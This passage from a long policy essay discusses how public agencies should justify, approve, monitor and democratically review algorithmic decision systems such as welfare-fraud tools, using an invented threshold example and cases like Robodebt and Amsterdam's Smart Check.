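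A laboratory test may last an hour, and staff may behave differently after six months. The trials in Colorado and Wisconsin were more informative because they measured what happened in real cases, but this required using the tools on real families and defendants. Reviewers could approve a limited randomised trial once the laboratory results look good, then decide on full adoption after seeing the trial's results. They would need to make clear that approving the trial does not mean approving full adoption.

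Putting the case in writing also makes it harder for leaders to blame their staff later. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief went on television to blame "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". But Green points out that the chief had himself admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If he had been required to justify that error rate publicly before using the system, the argument after the arrest would have been about his decision to use it.

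Much of the evidence for a justification has to come from the company selling the software, and companies often provide very little. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 disclosure forms that vendors had completed for the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies. The form has 23 open questions, including how the system works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. Most vendors described the intended use reasonably clearly. But 21 of the 39 forms contained no performance results, and 22 gave little or no information about training data. None of the performance figures that vendors did give came from a publicly available dataset, so an agency could not easily check or compare them.

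Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they saw the form partly as a way to attract customers, which makes sense because the coalition publishes the forms in a searchable registry. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". That leaves the agency to deal with the bias, and the agency still needs to show that it can do the review.

These forms are voluntary and mostly public, and vendors may disclose more in private. Some agencies used vague answers to prompt further questions. But an agency that copied such a form into its justification would be giving reviewers marketing material. The agency should test the system on its own past cases and make the vendor's cooperation a condition of the purchase.

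### Publication and approval

Green suggests different forms of approval for different levels of government. For a city, he points to a 2018 surveillance technology ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under it, a department must give the city council a report on a technology's proposed uses, impacts and governance. The council publishes the report, discusses it at an open meeting, and votes to approve or reject the proposal.

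For state and federal agencies, he suggests extending notice-and-comment, the procedure that American agencies already follow under the Administrative Procedure Act when they make regulations. It would work like this for an AI decision system:

1. The agency publishes its proposal, including the justification.
2. Anyone may send in comments during a set period.
3. The agency revises the proposal in the light of the comments.
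4. It publishes the final version with an explanation of how this responds to them.
5. If someone sues, a court can consider whether the agency took the comments seriously.

Suppose a disability charity comments that its members often move to be near carers, and that a fraud model treats frequent changes of address as suspicious. The agency would have to change the model or explain publicly why it had not. Officials already know the procedure, and it leaves a written record that a court can use.

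Notice-and-comment is a weak form of approval, however. The agency that wants the system also decides whether to go ahead, subject to the courts, whereas in Cambridge the council can refuse. This is not quite what Green describes as his second stage, approval by the public or an accountable body. Notice-and-comment also involves little deliberation, since people can send in comments without reading anyone else's or answering questions about their own. An independent body could instead read the comments, question the agency in public and then decide. Whether it should consist of experts, politicians or citizens chosen by lot, and how long it would need, are separate questions.

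In November 2025 the New York City Council passed a bill for an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, whose work would fall between an internal assessment and a public review. According to the New York City Council (2025), the office would analyse the tools that city agencies use, consider public input and take corrective action, and a companion bill would require it to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment. An earlier version of the office's bill, summarised in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), included a public platform where people could comment or ask questions about a specific tool. City & State (2026) reported that by July 2026 the city was late in setting up the office.

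### What reviewers would be judging: an illustration

This example and its figures are invented. An agency wants a software tool to choose which benefit applications its staff should investigate. The agency receives 10,000 applications, of which 300 (3 per cent) are irregular. The tool flags 70 per cent of the irregular applications and 8 per cent of the others.

It therefore flags 210 of the 300 irregular applications and misses 90. It also flags 776 of the 9,700 correct ones, so only about one in five of its 986 flags is right. Correct applications outnumber irregular ones by more than thirty to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives, although the tool is not especially bad at telling the two kinds apart.

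This is why the guidebook's question about rare events matters. If only 1 per cent of applications were irregular, about one in twelve of the same tool's flags would be correct, compared with about half if 10 per cent were irregular. A vendor that had tested its product where fraud was common could honestly report a much better result than the agency would get.

A single accuracy figure would be even less helpful. The tool classifies 9,134 of the 10,000 applications correctly, so the vendor could advertise it as 91 per cent accurate, even though a tool that flagged nobody would be 97 per cent accurate.

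Still, 776 wrong flags may be better than the alternative. If staff picked 986 applications at random, they would expect to find only about 30 irregular ones and investigate about 956 people who had done nothing wrong. Reviewers should compare the tool with whatever the agency does now, which might be random checks, tip-offs or the hunches of experienced staff.

The agency can also choose a stricter or looser threshold. The middle row of this table repeats the figures above, and the figures in the other two rows are also invented.

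| Threshold | Irregular applications flagged | Correct applications flagged | Share of flags that are right | Extra wrong flags for each extra right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 150 of 300 | 291 of 9,700 | 34% | 1.9 (compared with no tool) |
| Middle | 210 of 300 | 776 of 9,700 | 21% | 8.1 (compared with strict) |
| Loose | 255 of 300 | 1,746 of 9,700 | 13% | 21.6 (compared with middle) |

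Reviewers need the last column most. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches 60 more irregular applications and wrongly flags 485 more people, or about eight for each one caught. Moving on to the loose threshold wrongly flags nearly 22 more people for each additional application caught. If reviewers can agree on the most wrong flags they would accept to catch one more irregular application, they can use this table to choose the threshold. They should choose the middle threshold if they would accept up to nine, and the strict one if they would accept only three.

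The same reasoning gives a general rule for a tool whose scores are accurate probabilities. If reviewers would accept at most *r* wrong flags for each right one, the agency should flag an application only when its chance of being irregular is at least 1/(1 + *r*). If *r* is nine, this threshold is 10 per cent.

The figures in the table are matters of fact, so technical staff should supply them, with margins of error. Even these figures can be hard to establish, because an agency knows only about the irregularities it has found. To estimate the true total, it must check a random sample of applications, including ones that look fine.

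However, the definition of "irregular" is partly a policy choice. If the 300 include people who misread a confusing form, catching them is less valuable than catching 300 frauds, and rewriting the form might work better than any software. The agency also chooses what happens when someone is flagged. A request for one more payslip is a nuisance, and reviewers might tolerate several hundred unnecessary requests. If a flag stopped payment for six weeks, the same 776 errors could cause people to miss rent payments and meals. The agency could sharply reduce this harm without changing the model if it kept paying people while it checked.

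Reviewers also have to consider whom the errors affect. Suppose that a fifth of the people with correct applications belong to an ethnic minority, and that the tool wrongly flags 16 per cent of them but only 6 per cent of everyone else. The average is still 8 per cent and the total is still 776, but the minority would account for 310 of those wrong flags, or 40 per cent. A statistician can measure this gap if the agency holds the data, but reviewers have to decide whether to accept it, demand a different model or refuse the system. Under the guidebook, agencies consider how much each type of error harms the different communities affected. Those communities can judge this better than the people who built the tool.

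### What an approval should contain

The approval should specify the system's purpose, the model version, the threshold, and what may happen to a person the system flags. Otherwise, the agency could change almost everything the reviewers had examined. For the fraud tool, reviewers might approve the middle threshold for document checks only, and forbid staff to stop a payment until they have found something wrong. They might also require the agency to publish figures on wrong flags for each group. Green adds that agencies should track when staff override the system, including whether they do so more often for some racial groups.

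Such conditions will have little effect if the supplier's contract does not allow for them. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI. The city's contracts typically run for three years, and the interviewees said that officials who think of a new requirement during that time, such as more transparency, have to wait for the next tender. Reviewers should therefore see the proposal before the agency signs, or the contract should require the supplier to meet any conditions the reviewers set.

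An approval should also expire. According to the Amsterdam interviews, when a newly elected city government changes policy, nobody routinely checks whether existing software still carries out the previous government's policy. With an expiry date, the agency has to apply again and show how the system has performed, or stop using it. A sensible date would be some months before the contract ends, while the agency can still choose another supplier or none. Renewals take up reviewers' time, though, and could become a formality if there are too many.

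Some events, such as a new use for the system, should reopen the review before then. Amsterdam's camera cars read number plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking. The city also uses them to look for stolen vehicles and for cars that the police or prosecutors are seeking, and it has explored using them to tax outdoor advertising and find rubbish on the street. Someone who was happy with parking enforcement might well object to some of these other uses.

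The review should also reopen for a new model, but suppliers update software often, and reviewers cannot meet for every security patch. The agency could run each new version on the same set of past cases and compare the results with those of the approved version. If more than an agreed share of the outcomes changed, the reviewers would consider the system again.

An agreed limit on the error rate should allow for chance variation. Staff will learn how many of the fraud tool's flags were right when they investigate them. Suppose the approval requires a new review if the share of correct flags falls from the expected 21 per cent to 15 per cent. The tool produces about 82 flags a month, so the share would fall that low by chance alone in roughly one month in ten. Over a year's 986 flags, that would almost never happen by chance. The limit should therefore apply to a period longer than a month,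 or the agency should look for a run of bad months.

The agency will learn much less about the irregular applications that the tool misses, because nobody investigates those. It could check a random sample of unflagged applications, but only about 1 per cent of these are irregular. A sample of 500 would turn up around five, and the agency would have investigated the other 495 people only to measure the tool. Reviewers might reasonably decide that this is too many and accept knowing less about the applications the tool misses.

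Without a limit, a failing system can run for a long time. Kawakami and colleagues recount that Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detection system called MiDAS for more than two years before realising that over 90 per cent of its fraud flags were false. In the example, nearly 80 per cent of the tool's flags would be wrong even when it worked as planned. That may be tolerable if a flag leads to a request for a payslip, but not if it leads to an accusation of fraud, so reviewers should set the limit and the consequences of a flag together.

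### Appeals and pooled reports

People the system wrongly flags need a way to challenge the decision. Amsterdam lets drivers appeal against a parking fine on a website that shows them the photographs from the camera car. To challenge other decisions in the city, people usually complain to civil servants first, then go to an internal committee, the ombudsman, and finally a judge. Civil servants told Alfrink and colleagues that these procedures could be expensive and stressful, relied on paper mail, and made people feel like offenders. An approval could require a simpler procedure, with a deadline for the agency to reply and a person the applicant can talk to.

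Robodebt continued for years while a tribunal corrected individual debts on appeal. Alfrink and colleagues distinguish an appeal against one decision from a wider loop, in which the city studies all its appeals together and uses them to change the software or the policy. They found that the city had put more effort into individual appeals, and into involving residents in system design, than into this monitoring. One civil servant said that colleagues dismiss complainers as difficult, and suggested that after ten similar complaints "there might be something wrong so let us look at that".

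Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) develop this intuition into a proposal, first put forward in 2025, in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. In aggregated individual reporting, anyone affected by a particular system can report a bad experience with it. An administrator pools the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action, which distinguishes the process from a complaints inbox. The administrator might be the organisation that runs the system, a customer that uses it, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

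The model comes partly from medicine. American health agencies collect reports of health problems after vaccination in a database called VAERS. A single report proves very little, since people fall ill for many reasons, so the agencies look for problems that are reported more often than normal. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a reply. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints as a whole, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted.

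For a benefits system, the approval could define in advance what pattern of reports would count as evidence of a problem. In one of the paper's examples, a charity collects reports from rejected loan applicants who suspect that a bank's algorithm discriminated against them. It also records their demographic details and tests whether any group is over-represented. Because reports keep arriving, the charity needs a statistical test that it can repeat without increasing the risk of a false alarm. If the test shows that a group is over-represented, the charity investigates further or prepares a legal case.

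Few people have tried this on AI. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme in mainstream use that fitted their definition. They warn that people may not know they can report, may not bother, or may try to manipulate the results. An agency that collects reports on its own system can ignore them, while an outsider may run out of money and cannot force the agency to act. Approval before deployment could address this lack of power by requiring the agency to tell every flagged person how to report, pass the reports to the reviewers, and answer publicly once they reach an agreed level. The reviewers could suspend their approval if the answer is poor.

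Unequal reporting is a harder problem. Civil servants in Amsterdam told Alfrink and colleagues that richer neighbourhoods report more litter and get better service as a result. In the fraud example, the minority makes up a fifth of the people with correct applications but receives 40 per cent of the wrong flags. If all wrongly flagged people were equally likely to report the error, about 40 per cent of reports would come from the minority, and the problem would stand out. If members of the minority were half as likely to report as others, perhaps because they feared trouble with the agency, their share of reports would fall to 25 per cent. A test might then miss the problem, because that share is close to the minority's share of people with correct applications. The agency should therefore also contact a random sample of the people it has flagged and ask what happened to them.

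## Who should judge: experts, elected officials or ordinary citizens?

Green would leave approval to the public or to a democratically accountable body, which could mean a city council, a citizens' jury or a formal comment procedure. The choice matters because reviewers decide how many wrong flags are acceptable, and a panel of benefit claimants would probably accept a different number than a committee of fraud specialists would.

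Advocates of a larger public role often call it "democratising AI". *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: wider access to AI tools, wider involvement in building them, a wider share of the profits, and wider influence over the rules. These can conflict, since a public with influence over the rules might choose to restrict access. Only influence over the rules bears on who should review a public agency's system.

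### Four arguments for public deliberation

Supporters have at least four arguments for public deliberation. They rest on different premises, and they do not all favour the same reviewers.

One argument starts from the power public agencies have over people, such as a welfare agency's power to stop someone's income. An agency with that much power owes people reasons for how it uses it, and a chance to respond. They get neither if civil servants settle a system's design among themselves, so the agency should have to justify the design to them, or to a body that represents them, before using the system. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, base their version of this argument on the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions without any reciprocal control.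 They cite a study of Dutch municipalities that found civil servants often introduce algorithms on their own authority, without a political decision. They concede that a system ordered by an elected government would not dominate citizens in this way, though it could still oppress groups whose views nobody had considered.

This argument does not depend on deliberation producing better decisions. If an expert panel got better results, someone who supports public involvement only for its results would have to drop it, but Wielinga and Buijsman would still want affected people to have a say. They also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which an algorithm divided goods among group members. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people see it as fairer. Letting them discuss and change the division did, although 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Perhaps people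 valued being heard, or found that no better division was available. Either way, the result is slightly worrying because an agency might be able to make people feel fairly treated without altering its plans.

Another argument concerns trade-offs such as the threshold in the fraud example, which depends on how many wrong flags are worth accepting to catch one more irregular application. Statisticians have no special authority on that question. If citizens are political equals, such questions belong to them or to people they have chosen. This argument rules out leaving the matter to technical staff, but it does not favour a citizens' jury over an elected council. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, similarly proposes that residents have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and that experts work within the limits residents set.

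This division is harder to keep in practice, because whoever decides which harms to measure has already influenced the choice before citizens see the evidence. The argument for letting citizens judge is also weaker where people agree on the goal. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss a paper by the philosopher Holm, who holds that accuracy and fairness can be enough to make an algorithm that decides medical referrals legitimate. That is plausible for a scan that either shows a tumour or does not, but less so for child protection, where people disagree about how much risk justifies removing a child. The argument for citizens also assumes that people without technical training can follow the evidence, which researchers have to test.

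Affected people also know things that developers do not. Former claimants, for instance, might have been able to explain why most people in the Robodebt pilots never made contact. If such knowledge would change the design and the agency cannot get it from its own records, it should ask for it. This is a reason to consult people who have dealt with the agency rather than a random sample of the population. It does not by itself justify giving them any power, since the agency can learn from them without doing so.

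Panels could exploit the people who sit on them. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who warns that institutions may take knowledge from marginalised people mainly for their own benefit. A claimant who spends her evenings explaining why letters go unanswered might only help the agency collect debts more efficiently. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, letting them choose which issues to raise, and recording what they said so that others can check whether it had any effect. Some people who receive benefits are too ill to work or sit on panels, so the agency would have to find another way to learn what they need.

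The last argument is that public review makes it easier to hold an agency to account afterwards. An agency that has stated its reasons in public cannot easily give different ones later, and courts, auditors and journalists can compare the record with what happened. Robodebt's planners would have found it harder to claim at a public hearing that the law did not need to change. But any body that takes evidence in public and publishes it could serve this purpose, including a committee of councillors.

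### Himmelreich's objections

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He makes five objections:

1. The demand rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a real need for legitimation.
2. It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing structures of governance.
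3. It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
4. It is morally myopic, and so creates oversights and moral problems of its own.
5. It is the wrong kind of response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that prompt it.

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, set out Himmelreich's argument that democratic participation needs a justification because it is expensive and slow and may lead to worse decisions. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or their involvement in a shared system of cooperation could justify it, but Himmelreich holds that AI creates none of these. In his view, where AI is coercive, as in courts or public administration, the institution was already coercive, and AI's effects come from the social structures around it.

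Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, which is a kind of coercion, and that nobody can separate a system's effects from those of the institution using it. The first point stretches the word "coercion" a long way. For public agencies, Wielinga and Buijsman answer more simply that fraud detection and predictive policing are plainly coercive and so need democratic approval by Himmelreich's own criteria. He could still say that the agency had its powers before it bought the software, and that the law granting them was sufficient approval. His first objection therefore depends heavily on his second, that existing institutions already provide the approval needed.

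Whether they do is partly a question of fact. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that general laws leave most design choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text would not mean that voters had decided to let AI replace translators. Robodebt is a clearer case, since all the institutions Himmelreich relies on were in place, but the proposal that reached Cabinet left out averaging. This is a good reason to have somebody with authority judge design choices, but not yet a reason to give that role to ordinary citizens.

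Himmelreich argues that the most marginalised people lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part, so participation favours people who are already better off. Paying participants would help with the money. *The urban right to AI* adds that cities already consult the public about physical infrastructure, and that the costs of consultation should be compared with those of a harmful system and scaled to the risk. By that measure, a review of Robodebt would have been worthwhile, because it would have cost far less than the refunds. But most systems would do less harm than Robodebt did. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, describe a hypothetical British citizens' assembly on AI in which 100 members deliberate for 60 hours each. That is 6,000 hours of citizens' time, without counting staff and witnesses. A government that put 20 systems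 a year through the same process would need the equivalent of about 70 people working full time. A jury of 20 that met for 30 hours would need a tenth as much time per system, but even that makes sense only when the stakes are high.

Himmelreich's fifth objection is that democracy "is not well-equipped" to respond to injustice and oppression. Wielinga and Buijsman think that a process in which oppressed groups have effective representation would probably help, but they concede that there may be better ways to prevent discrimination. Himmelreich seems at least partly right, because a representative group of citizens might accept a system that wrongly flags members of an unpopular minority at a high rate. Laws against discrimination therefore have to bind the reviewers as well as the agency.

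Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government rather than leave AI to engineers, and Maas and Moreno Inglés describe him as endorsing a deliberative approach. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also favours indirect democratic oversight, out of concern that wide participation would be cumbersome and burden citizens heavily. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) think critics have given up on participation too quickly. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, they identify eight sceptical arguments that they regard as misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks. An elected committee that questioned an agency in public before each major deployment would satisfy much of what Himmelreich asks for, since his objections apply mainly to a review open to everyone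 on every issue.

### Why people who were not selected should accept the result

A small jury avoids the burden of mass participation, but the philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) and earlier work, objects to giving such mini-publics the power to make binding decisions. She argues, roughly, that political authority is legitimate only if those who must obey can see its decisions as justified to them. The members of a mini-public hear evidence and arguments that others have not heard, and often change their minds as a result. They then no longer think as the wider public does, so nobody can say that the public would agree with them. Everyone else has neither heard the reasons nor chosen the members, and cannot vote them out. In her view, accepting the decision anyway would be blind deference rather than self-government.

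Suppose a citizens' jury approves the middle threshold in the fraud example, and the agency then wrongly flags a woman who was not on the jury. If she asks why she should put up with this, telling her that 20 people she never met thought carefully about the threshold for a week is a weak answer.

Defenders of binding mini-publics reply that members soon return to ordinary life under the same rules as everyone else, and that anyone could have been selected. Members can also publish their reasons, broadcast the hearings and take questions from the public while they deliberate. Defenders add that elections do not meet Lafont's standard either, since campaigns rarely give voters good reasons for particular policies. This last reply has some force, but voters can at least remove a councillor, while an equal chance of selection gives no say to the people who are not selected.

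Most people in Ireland, France and Iceland supported the recommendations of prominent national mini-publics. But surveys have found little support for giving such bodies binding power, and general disapproval of using them to replace elected institutions. A jury on a county's fraud software would also get much less attention than a national assembly on abortion or the climate, so fewer people would know the reasons for its recommendations.

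Lafont objects to giving mini-publics binding power, but she would still use them to bring arguments into wider public debate, challenge prevailing opinion, and show governments where policy has moved away from what people would want on reflection. An elected body that received a jury's findings and then made the decision itself would address most of her concern. Her argument applies at least as strongly to an expert committee with binding power, which would be unlikely to include the woman flagged for fraud.

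### Temporary juries and lasting groups

Some political scientists make a more practical criticism. They see democracy as a continuing contest between organised groups such as parties, unions, churches and campaigns. The losers accept a result because they expect another chance to win, and people who meet repeatedly learn to compromise. A jury that sits for a few weekends has no supporters to defend its findings after it disbands. These critics cite the citizens' assemblies that President Emmanuel Macron set up in France, which they think failed to relieve public discontent. The popularity of the French recommendations does not refute this criticism, because even a popular recommendation needs somebody with power to carry it out.

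They prefer examples like the one in David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022), a study of the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys across the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate but later had to include patients and donors' families. The groups disagreed about what fairness required, for instance over how much a patient's age should count. After about a decade, they reached a compromise that most could accept.

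Kidney patients were well placed to organise because they had a lasting interest in one algorithm and regular contact with doctors. People wrongly flagged by a fraud model are scattered, may not know that software was involved, and often do not want their neighbours to know that they claim benefits. In many cases, the harm would be done before they could organise. A jury can be convened without a movement behind it, but after it disbands, the agency will need to answer to a permanent body that can check whether it has kept to the conditions.

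### Consultation as cover

The most damaging objection in practice may be that consultation helps agencies do what they had already decided to do. Maas and Moreno Inglés describe "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its plans look legitimate. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a paper on American public agencies, argues that participatory governance has become very good at documenting what communities say without letting it limit the institution's power. Agencies treat participation as a source of better information but don't share their authority. Green similarly complains that human oversight gives false reassurance.

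In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on a "ladder". On the bottom rungs, officials educate or manipulate people into supporting a plan. The middle rungs are tokenism, where officials consult people but give their views little weight. Citizens share or control the decision only on the top rungs. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that real control would have to include the option of refusing a system altogether, which organisers often leave off the agenda.

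An outsider can check whether a review is for show. It probably is if the agency signed the contract before the first meeting, or if the reviewers may discuss the wording of the letters but not whether to send them. An outsider can learn more from what the agency changed, and whether it has ever dropped a system because of a review, than from a long report of everyone's comments, which proves little.

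### Four possible reviewing bodies

The objections apply more to some kinds of reviewers than to others. This table compares an elected council, an appointed expert committee, a panel of affected people and a mini-public.

| Body | Whom it represents | What it knows | Who might capture it | Who can remove its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected council | Voters, most of whom may never deal with the agency | Budgets, local politics and competing demands, but usually little about statistics | Party leaders, suppliers who lobby, and a majority hostile to claimants | Voters, at the next election |
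| Expert committee | Nobody, since members speak for their own judgement | Statistics, law, and research on similar systems | The agency that appoints it, or companies that fund its members' work | Whoever appointed them |
| Panel of affected people | People whose cases the system will handle, or the better organised among them | How the agency treats people in practice, and what a mistake costs them | Groups that claim to speak for others, or an agency on which members depend for income | The groups that nominated them, or the agency if it chose them |
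| Mini-public | A cross-section of the population | Everyday life, and whatever the witnesses explain | Whoever writes the question and chooses the witnesses | Usually nobody, but it disbands after reporting |

Real bodies can differ considerably from these types. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, resembles the panel, and the ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police in England resembles the expert committee.

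Independence is most clearly a problem for an expert committee. If the agency under review appoints the members, it can decline to reappoint those who challenge it. Fixed terms and appointment by parliament would reduce this problem, but they would not give the members authority over trade-offs. Such a committee is therefore best used to check the agency's figures and explain them to others.

Affected people know most about the harm done by false positives, but false negatives affect people too. In child protection, a system's errors can affect a parent who is wrongly investigated or a child who is wrongly rated as safe. A panel of parents would hear more about the first error than the second. Such a panel should be able to question the agency and have the agency's answers published, but it should not decide alone what threshold the system uses.

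A mini-public is better placed to be impartial between the two groups, but it may include hardly anyone from either. Suppose 3 per cent of adults receive the benefit. A randomly drawn jury of 20 would contain no recipients 54 per cent of the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). With an assembly of 100, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, though three recipients among 100 people might still struggle to be heard. Organisers can reserve seats for recipients, which weakens the claim that the jury mirrors the population, or have a separate panel of recipients give evidence to the jury.

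It is hard to hold a citizens' jury accountable if it has disbanded by the time its advice proves wrong. Ancient Athens chose many of its officials by lot, made them account for their conduct when their term ended, and let the popular assembly remove them earlier. Punishing modern jurors for an honest judgement would be a bad idea and would deter people from serving, but a jury can at least publish its reasons, including those of members who disagreed.

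Elected councils have the best claim to the final decision, especially on policing, although they are weakest at handling detail and representing groups with few votes. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper broadly favourable to participation, accepts that participation is not the best way to settle norms that belong in law, and that the coercive enforcement of law needs stronger forms of legitimacy. Councillors can also be questioned for years afterwards about what they approved.

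### Advisory, must-respond and binding powers

Even a well-chosen body achieves little if the agency can ignore it. The Democracy Levels framework, by Ovadya and colleagues, ranks arrangements by how much decision-making power an authority has transferred to a democratic process. They illustrate it with rules on AI persuasion, but the examples here apply it to a jury reviewing the fraud tool.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
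|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The agency sets the threshold |
| 1 | Informs the decision | The jury asks for fewer wrong flags, and the agency decides what to do about it |
| 2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect by default | The jury chooses the strict threshold, which applies unless the minister vetoes or amends it under a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The agency must use the strict threshold if this is lawful and feasible |
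| 4 | Starts automatically as well as binding | Every high-stakes system triggers a review of this kind |
| 5 | Decides how decisions are made | Democratic bodies also control when reviews happen and how they work |

The framework places advisory power at Level 1 and has no separate level for a duty to respond. In the hypothetical British assembly, the government promises to reply publicly to the main recommendations but remains free to reject them, so the assembly is still at Level 1. This classification understates the difference that a duty to respond makes. A minister who has to explain a refusal is in a less comfortable position than one who can ignore the report, and explanation is part of accountability under Bovens's definition.

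At Level 2, the jury's decision goes ahead unless the minister openly blocks it, whereas with an advisory jury, the agency's plan goes ahead unless someone stops it. A Level 2 jury must therefore produce something the agency can use directly, such as a threshold or a rule that no payment stops before a check, rather than a general request for fairness.

Giving a jury binding power can weaken accountability. The framework describes power moving from a "unilateral authority" that faces no meaningful checks, which fits a technology company better than a welfare agency. The agency already answers to a minister, and the minister to parliament. If a jury sets a binding threshold that goes badly wrong, the minister can truthfully tell parliament that the choice was not hers, and the jury will have disbanded, so it cannot answer for the choice either. At Level 2, the minister either lets the jury's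 decision stand or vetoes it, and she can answer for either choice. Binding power may also require new legislation, because an official legally required to make a decision usually cannot delegate it.

How much power a process should have also depends on its quality. Ovadya and colleagues ask, among other things, whether participants are representative and informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can understand it. Giving a poor process a higher level of power would commit the agency to poor decisions. More powerful processes are also not always more representative. Meta's Oversight Board, which judges disputes over content on the company's platforms, was not designed to represent the public, but Ovadya and colleagues place its rulings on individual posts at Level 4. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but only inform the company's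 decisions, which is Level 1.

On one view, the moral case for handing over power is stronger when a decision affects third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. A fraud model for a national benefit meets all three conditions. Claimants, for example, cannot get the benefit elsewhere. Emergencies and clear existing law weaken the case for handing over more power.

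Starting reviews automatically, as Level 4 does, may matter more than making their results binding. If the agency chooses when to hold a review, it can review a harmless chatbot and skip the fraud model. The framework adds automatic starts only to binding processes, but a law could instead require a review of every high-stakes system and give the reviewers weaker powers.

For a system of that kind, a reasonable arrangement would have experts check the figures, affected people give evidence on the harms, and a jury recommend a threshold and conditions. These would apply unless an elected council or minister rejected them and published the reasons. The final say would then stay with someone voters can remove. This arrangement is an inference from the arguments, and no one has shown that it works better than a competent council committee, which would cost less.

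### Handing decisions to AI

Some people in the AI industry have discussed whether sufficiently capable AI might eventually make the decisions itself. On 25 November 2026, Axios published Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Amanda Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Mills's article described a belief among some people at the AI company Anthropic that very advanced AI could take over some decision-making from humans. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta had warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI against a loss of "agency and control".

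Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios covered his reply in Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Amodei opposes handing governance over to AI, but he thinks more autonomy is often desirable for particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

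The executives were arguing about far more powerful systems than most agencies use, and they all have commercial reasons to reassure the public. The distinction is still useful for public agencies, but it is hard to apply. Working out one person's debt looks like a task, while deciding that an annual average is good enough evidence of a debt is governing, and Robodebt used the same few lines of arithmetic for both.

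## What happened when public bodies reviewed real systems?

Few governments have given outside reviewers much power over an AI decision system, but some have asked them to assess real systems. None of the bodies described here is a mini-public. In Amsterdam, a council of welfare claimants and their advocates considered a model that would screen benefit applications. In the English West Midlands, a committee made up mostly of academics and other professionals advises the police on new tools. In some American cities, the police can acquire surveillance technology only after the elected council votes to approve it.

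### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payments can be delayed while they work. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model to take over the caseworker's initial review. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find real errors in a larger share of cases. According to a projection in one internal document, the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

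Much of what outsiders know about the project comes from journalists at MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave them several versions of the model and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. They published a joint article, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), and Lighthouse Reports published the technical analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

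The model scored each application on 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. A score above 0.56 marked the application as worth investigating. The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned partly from investigators' earlier choices, and the city admitted that the labels on those cases were open to subjective interpretation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

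### The participation council's advice

The Participation Council advised the city on work and welfare. It had up to 15 members, some of them claimants and others from groups that represented claimants. The project team first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, members heard about the model's purpose, data and variables, an analysis of its bias, and how it would change the work of staff. They questioned the team, later deliberated by themselves, and were still not persuaded after two further meetings.

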